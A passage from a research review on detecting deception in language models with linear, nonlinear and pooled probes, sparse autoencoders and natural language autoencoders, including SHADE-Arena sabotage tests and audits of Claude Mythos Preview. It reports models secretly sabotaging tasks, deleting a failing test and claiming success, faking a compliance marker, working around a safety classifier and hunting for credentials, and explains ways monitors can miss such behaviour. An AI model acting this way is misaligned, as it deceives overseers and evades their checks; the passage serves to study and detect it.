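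A separate experiment produced a large gap without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different system prompts about deceiving rivals. For one prompt, a newly trained probe and a probe trained under another prompt both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986. Across 14 prompts, newly trained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who retrained the probe for each prompt might have concluded that some prompts made the model hide the truth.

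The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating truth from the expected answer. Jayabahu did not test whether aliasing caused the failures that other researchers have reported. The system prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

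To address the last point, Jayabahu tested bits that the model had to infer. A prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. The bit is then the XOR of which queue is longer and whether the rule assigns 1 to P being shorter or longer. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This is a small example of a logical combination becoming linearly readable partway through a network. In the repeat of this experiment, though, the model lied in only 54.5% of conversations with rivals, and attempts to train a model to lie reliably on the task failed.

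A probe's ability to detect the truth also didn't mean that adding its direction would make the model answer truthfully. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction from the better probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In another version of Gemma, which had only been instructed to lie, the direction from the probe trained on allies changed the answers more than the direction from the probe that detected the truth better. The probe trained on allies may have partly learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which would explain this result.

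### Linear probes and more expressive ones

The strongest tests on sabotage come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, at the research organisation FAR.AI. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. Most labels depend only on the conversation, such as whether a response contradicts an earlier tool result. They trained four kinds of probe on models of up to hundreds of billions of weights:

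- A linear probe reads one token. It consists of separate probes at six layers, whose outputs are averaged.
- An MLP probe reads the same token at the same layers, but each part has a hidden layer of 256 neurons.
- A covariance probe reads many tokens and all six layers together. It uses the average activations and how pairs of learned components vary together.
- An axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same tokens and layers.

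They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent is given an ordinary task and secretly instructed to carry out a harmful task as well. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe had to flag every step from the agent's first harmful action onwards.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's visible actions. On the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were mostly within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, on which the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP probe 0.94 and the other two 0.98.

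The table shows each probe's AUROC on held-out conversations similar to its training data, and the share of harmful SHADE-Arena steps it caught when it falsely flagged 1% of harmless steps.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra, AUROC | Nemotron-3 Ultra, steps caught | Kimi K3, AUROC | Kimi K3, steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9688 | 45.6% | 0.9230 | 16.4% |
| MLP | 0.9823 | 39.2% | 0.9173 | 30.5% |
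| Covariance | 0.9978 | 29.1% | 0.9985 | 64.5% |
| Axial | 0.9985 | 29.9% | 0.9988 | 61.2% |

(The AUROC for the linear and MLP probes is the average over their six layers.)

The linear and MLP probes read the same activations, so comparing them isolates the effect of nonlinearity. On a third model, Qwen3.5-397B, the AUROC rose from 0.925 with the linear probe to 0.956 with the MLP probe. On Kimi K3, the MLP probe did slightly worse with the settings in the table, although settings chosen for that model raised its AUROC to 0.946. These small differences are uncertain because the linear probe was still improving at the highest learning rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried, so better training might reduce its disadvantage.

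The covariance and axial probes, which read many tokens and layers together, reached an AUROC close to 1, but they are also nonlinear. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test a linear probe on the same tokens and layers, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the wider input and how much from the nonlinearity. Results on a second benchmark, BashArena, suggest that the wider input mattered more. On Kimi K3, both one-token probes scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the question, while the two wider probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99. A one-token probe with an added hidden layer still scored far below the wider probes.

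Probes that scored higher on held-out conversations also didn't always detect sabotage better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught more harmful steps than any other probe, despite having the lowest AUROC on the training-style data. The more expressive probes may have fitted details of those conversations that were less useful for detecting sabotage.

The linear probe's success shows that information about the sabotage is linearly readable after the added question, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", but not necessarily at the moment of sabotage. As the model processes the question, its attention layers can gather evidence from the whole conversation and write a summary to the last token, where the probe can read it.

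The probes also detected some lies that can't be recognised from the text. In one test, two models gave similar denials of having a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Its median AUROC across eight models with different hidden goals was 0.908. The model's tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about its honesty did as well, with a median of 0.913. On false answers about topics that are politically sensitive in China, all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Some lies of this kind can therefore be detected without a nonlinear readout.

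*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that linear probes could still detect dishonesty in Qwen3-14B even after training that rewarded low scores on dishonesty probes.

### Pooling scores over a long text

Google's work on Gemini separates pooling from nonlinearity more clearly, although it concerns requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

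A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which dilutes the evidence in a long prompt. If ten tokens in a row score 10 in a 900,000-token prompt and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0001. Another method keeps a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. In this example, that value is almost 10. Both methods use the same kind of linear score for each token and differ only in how they combine the scores.

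| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless conversations about security flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |

Changing the pooling almost eliminated misses on long prompts but greatly increased false alarms. A harmless prompt with many tokens has many chances to exceed the threshold once by accident.

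The attention probe passes each token through a small nonlinear network and learns how much weight to give it. It still missed 87.88% of the long attacks, so a nonlinear readout was not enough by itself. Taking the highest score over windows of ten tokens reduced the misses to 3.03%, with far fewer false alarms than the linear version. The nonlinear readout may have contributed to that advantage, but the two probes also used different windows and weights. Training the original attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but at 22 times the training cost.

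A probe that takes the maximum score across windows and raises an alarm when that maximum exceeds a threshold computes an OR over the windows. This isn't a single linear readout, but it fits Boolean composition well because each input to the OR can be a linear reading. So if a pooled probe beats a one-token linear probe, that isn't necessarily evidence against Boolean composition.

### What causes most of the failures

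Poor training data seem to cause the largest failures. In Kumar's style tests, adding more styles to the training data raised a linear probe's score on the 27-billion-parameter model by almost 0.5. No change to the readout alone has produced such a large gain on deception. A linear probe's failure on new data should therefore not count as evidence that a model represents deception nonlinearly unless a linear probe trained on suitable data also fails.

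Differences between kinds of deception explain part of the rest. In Natarajan and colleagues' tests, matching the instructions to the kind of deception closed about a third of the gap between the original score and a near-perfect one. This is probably an overestimate because they chose the best instructions after seeing the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that variety mattered less in a large dataset. With 39,000 training conversations, using 28 types instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005. But they trained only on false statements, so a misleading answer made up of true statements might still need a different probe.

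The measured benefit of a nonlinear readout is smaller. When the linear and nonlinear probes read the same activations, it ranged from zero on Kumar's factual questions to about 0.05 on SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3. The tested probes' gains don't show how much nonlinear computation deception involves because, as with refusal, a linearly readable signal could be the output of a long computation in earlier layers.

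## What a nonlinear or distributed remainder means for detecting deception

Poor training data seems to explain most of the deception probes' failures so far. But a detector could also fail because the sign of deception is in the remainder, the part of a computation that linear features and logic don't explain. The remedy depends on why the sign is hard to find.

| Why the sign is hard to find | Effect on a detector | Possible remedy |
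|---|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks a feature for it | A monitor built on dictionary features misses it, but a linear probe can still find it | A probe, or a dictionary trained on more relevant text |
| Only a nonlinear classifier can read it | Every linear probe at that point in the network fails | A nonlinear classifier, or a linear probe at a later layer |
| It is spread over many tokens or layers | A detector that reads one token at one layer gets only weak evidence | Combining many readings |
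| No internal state marks the behaviour as deceptive | A detector may recognise familiar cases but not new ones | Checking the behaviour itself, or detecting abilities that deception requires |

### What each kind of remainder does to a detector

A model trained to have a hidden motive is a likely example of a missing feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for some of its habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, AI agents investigating the same model succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents that had taught the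 model about those errors. The idea therefore seems to have a direction, but general text contained too few examples for an autoencoder to learn it.

A nonlinear signal of deception is harder to find than a linear one. If the model were deceptive exactly when two on/off features matched, no weighted sum of those features could separate the deceptive cases from the honest ones, as with XOR. A small nonlinear classifier could learn to separate them with enough labelled examples. A linear probe might also succeed at a later layer, as one did when Gemma 2 9B had to infer a secret bit. In the published comparisons on deception, nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones on the same activations.

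When a signal is spread out, each reading may be almost useless alone. Suppose deception raises a probe's score by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 400 tokens, with independent noise. One token gives an AUROC of 0.53. Averaging all 400 divides the noise by 20, which increases the difference to two standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.92. But averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens, as with the long prompts in the Gemini tests.

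Both patterns occur in practice. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used an autoencoder that describes activations in words. When Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken, signs of the invention were about equally common throughout the invented passage, and averaging over more tokens helped until the window extended beyond the passage. When the model was concealing a secret word, the word was easiest to recover at the start of the reply, so averaging made it harder to find. For six of the secret words, activations from an earlier layer revealed the word more reliably than those from the layer the autoencoder was trained on.

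Combining readings doesn't help if no internal state distinguishes deception from honesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate this with a program that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Some of the stored answers may be lies, but the lookup works the same way for all of them, so a classifier trained on some of the lies could not recognise the others. A more realistic possibility is tacit knowledge, as when a chess program often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, just because its search through possible moves keeps finding them. Smith and colleagues don't think current language models work in quite this way.

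### Episodes caught and variance explained

No one has measured what share of deceptive episodes a detector of linear features would be unable to read. An invented example shows how much this share matters. Suppose that 80% of episodes run through readable features and that a detector catches 90% of them. It catches only 1% of the other 20%. Overall it catches

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.722,

or 72.2%. Catching every readable episode would raise this only to 80.2%. A developer who had tested the detector on nothing but readable episodes would still expect it to catch 90%. The detector misses 27.8% of all episodes, and 71% of those it misses are unreadable. Fixing whatever the detector finds would therefore leave a model whose remaining deception is mostly of the unreadable kind.

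The variance that a description leaves unexplained has no fixed relation to the unreadable share, so it can't be used to estimate that share. Suppose that a layer's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and that one direction carries only a single bit, which is +0.1 when the model is concealing something and −0.1 when it isn't. If both values are equally common, the bit has a variance of 0.01, which is 0.001% of the total. A description that explains 95% of the variance leaves out 50 units, or 5,000 times the bit's variance. It could omit the bit completely, and so could a description that explains 99.99%.

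A linear probe on the original activations could still read the bit perfectly, because it needs only the sign. Explained variance therefore sets no lower or upper limit on how much deception a detector can catch. In a real network, noise might make such a weak signal unreadable, but only the noise along that direction would matter, not the total. Similarly, the size of the nonlinear part of a sparse autoencoder's error doesn't show how much that part matters to deception.

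### Why a large remainder may be harmless

A detector needs only a correlate of deception, something that is reliably present when the model deceives and rarely present otherwise. It doesn't need to explain how the model deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this to questioning a human suspect. Interrogators can use signs of stress because people are often stressed when they lie, even though lying doesn't require stress. Similarly, a model might have a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them. This feature could help detect the model's lies even if it played no part in producing them. If every deceptive episode had such a correlate, a detector could catch them all even if most of the computation remained unexplained.

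*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) gives a reason to expect an internal correlate of deception. To deceive only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses, a model probably needs a strong and consistent representation of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding the truth. It could reflexively deny being misaligned without such a representation. The team also expects ordinary training to leave these representations largely intact, because the model's other abilities depend on them. It concedes that linear probes can read only linear features and may pick out the wrong ones. The argument is most convincing for deception that takes planning, and the success of linear probes on sabotage tests supports it. It gives less reason to expect a correlate of habitual deception that takes no planning.

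Anthropic relied on correlates when it audited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 report. The company chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then flagged training transcripts in which any of these features peaked unusually high. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. The auditors could find this episode without explaining the rest of the model's computation.

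The correlates were far from perfect. Anthropic had to remove groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing also became active when the model emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them.

The strength of a feature could also change its effect. In one transcript, an early version of the model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it did not have. Suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, but by making the model refuse to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, and stronger amplification then reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness.

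A Boolean description would miss this effect, because an on/off value cannot distinguish a moderate level that encourages misbehaviour from a high level that prevents it. The result is only suggestive, since amplifying a direction at every token may produce activations that never occur naturally. It means that a strong monitor reading may precede either a harmful action or a refusal, so an alarm is a reason to examine the transcript but is not enough to conclude that the model misbehaved.

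### Short circuits that no one can predict from examples

A large remainder may be harmless, and deception could go undetected even if there were no remainder. Even if a model's behaviour followed a short formula over readable on/off inputs, an observer might be unable to learn the formula from examples.

The standard example comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key and returns bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips without the key, even after seeing many inputs and outputs. Such a function can still be compact. The AES cipher is designed to behave this way, and a circuit of some tens of thousands of logic gates can compute it, whereas a table of its outputs for every 128-bit input would have about 3 × 10³⁸ rows.

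Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, applies this to a model that misbehaves on inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function. The theorem is that no efficient algorithm can predict which inputs trigger the misbehavior meaningfully better than chance. Suppose an efficient algorithm could classify 60% of new inputs correctly. We could then test it on an unknown function that was either pseudorandom or generated by coin flips. It would be right about 60% of the time in the first case but only 50% in the second, so we could use its score to tell which function it was. But a pseudorandom function is by definition one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption.

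Haralambiev uses this result to argue that probes may be unable to detect a misaligned model that treats its harmful behaviour as right. The argument extends the theorem from inputs to activations, reasoning that the activations can be computed efficiently from the inputs. This step is doubtful because computing the activations requires the key, which is built into the model's weights. If the model uses the function to decide when to misbehave, the function's output has to appear somewhere in its activations. A probe therefore has access to information that the algorithm in the theorem lacks.

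The theorem therefore limits behavioural testing more than it limits probes. Testers could observe many examples and still fail to predict the next one, although a probe trained on the same examples might detect the decision once the model has made it. There is also no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a pseudorandom function. Haralambiev acknowledges a similar objection to earlier results, which assume an attacker deliberately hides the harmful behaviour. The theorem shows that Boolean structure alone can't guarantee detection, but it doesn't show that real models are likely to be this hard to predict.

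### Whether deception corresponds to anything in the network

A more basic objection is that "deception" may be the wrong kind of thing to look for in a network. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes intentional from algorithmic descriptions. An intentional description explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, as in "the model wants to be deployed, so it is failing the test on purpose". An algorithmic description explains how the network computes its output. Strategic deception is an intentional description, and it may not correspond to any single algorithmic state.

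Some intentional descriptions, such as "the model has decided to refuse", have a simple algorithmic counterpart, in this case the refusal direction. But a model might represent the same fact in several overlapping ways, or produce deception from many simpler states that also occur in honest behaviour. Looking for a single internal state that corresponds to deception could then be a mistake, which Angelou and Smith illustrate with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is, not realising that it is the way these parts are organised rather than another building.

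This is a problem for logical rules. A rule for deception might be "believes the code is unsafe AND reports that it is safe AND intends the user to rely on it". A reader can check the report in the text, but the belief and the intention may not be features a probe could read. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Several slightly different beliefs may predict the behaviour equally well, so there may be no fact about which one the model holds.

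The objection shows only that a single deception feature may not exist. Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling what the user believes, knowing whether one is being tested, and pursuing a goal over a long period. Models use these abilities often enough that researchers can train classifiers for them without waiting for a model to scheme. But honest tasks require them too. A good tutor has to model what a student believes, for example, so a detector would need to recognise a suspicious combination of abilities.

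### The shortage of labelled examples

Researchers also need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, both to train a detector and to test it. Smith and colleagues consider the lack of such examples the main obstacle to progress.

One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A single transcript can't show which kind of deception occurred, so an experimenter has to change what the target seems to believe and check whether the deceiver's behaviour changes too.

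A probe could also succeed on deception tests by detecting that the model is playing a role, instead of detecting deception. One scenario in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test, on which linear probes have scored very well, also gives the model a character to play.

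A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though it identifies itself correctly in other conversations.

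Labeling errors can be mistaken for a nonlinear remainder. Suppose half of the examples are deceptive and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. A detector that perfectly separated deception from honesty would have a measured AUROC of 0.80. A researcher might then try a more complicated detector to recover the missing 0.20, even though the labels cause the whole shortfall.

Smith and colleagues don't think any existing workaround fully solves the problem. A model's written reasoning sometimes states a plan to deceive, which clearly labels the response as deceptive. But labelling every other response as honest would mislabel any deception the model doesn't write down, and those are the cases where a detector of internal states would be most useful. Testing whether a model says something it believes is false is easier than testing whether it is deceiving strategically, but it still requires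 knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about agents that work on real tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict its claims.

### Decoding activations into words

Some newer tools need neither linear features nor examples labelled as deceptive. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in English. One modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the recovered activations explained 60–80% of the variance. Because the verbalizer is a complete language model, it might be able to read nonlinear information that a linear probe would miss.

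Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of those descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding work but more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. They then added or subtracted directions that represent being tested. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations in this experiment, so the verbalizer used at least some linear information. The experiment doesn't show whether it also used nonlinear information.

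In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features as well as these descriptions. One task prohibited macros, but the model used them and added an unused variable called No_macro_used, set to True. The model's written output did not mention a grader, but the descriptions called the variable a "compliance marker" and included the phrase "possibly to cheat detection".

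In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions referred to a grader, for example by mentioning a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects the autoencoder was too small to learn one, which would make this a missing feature rather than a nonlinear signal. The evidence is inconclusive because the system prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, and Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader influenced the model in either case.

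The two tools can also give different impressions of the same event. When a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not that it considered this wrong. Whether the episode counts as deception depends on what the model believed, which neither tool establishes.

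The descriptions often contain false details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a news report on the research, about 64% of claims about general topics were correct, compared with 24% of claims about specifics such as quotations and numbers. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the transcript, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

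Good reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The words alone may be enough to recover the activation, in which case the claim about the decision could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the text. Other claims need an independent check, such as an intervention. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest to obtain for hidden goals and strategic deception, where the tool is most needed.

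The verbalizer may also be guessing from the surrounding text, though *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It tested models trained to hint at different secret words without saying them. The verbalizer's descriptions could reveal different words even when the models received the same text, so the information must have come from the activations. But if a description doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a related tool, which answers questions about activations, can fail to report a concept that they contain.

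Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle of this kind on their eight models with hidden goals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 across the models. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, it caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models, but only 6% from the eighth. The oracle was trained on activations from the original model, not from the versions with hidden goals, which may explain some of its failures.

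Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run, since they write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a monitor has to choose which tokens to describe. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did. The descriptions also depend on the layer. For the model with a hidden motive, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model biases, while descriptions from a later layer mentioned only the individual habits.

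More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor reading more layers and tokens clearly improved the descriptions' ability to show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Distinguishing strategic deception from a reflex requires this kind of prediction, because the two differ in what the model would have done if the user had believed something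 else.
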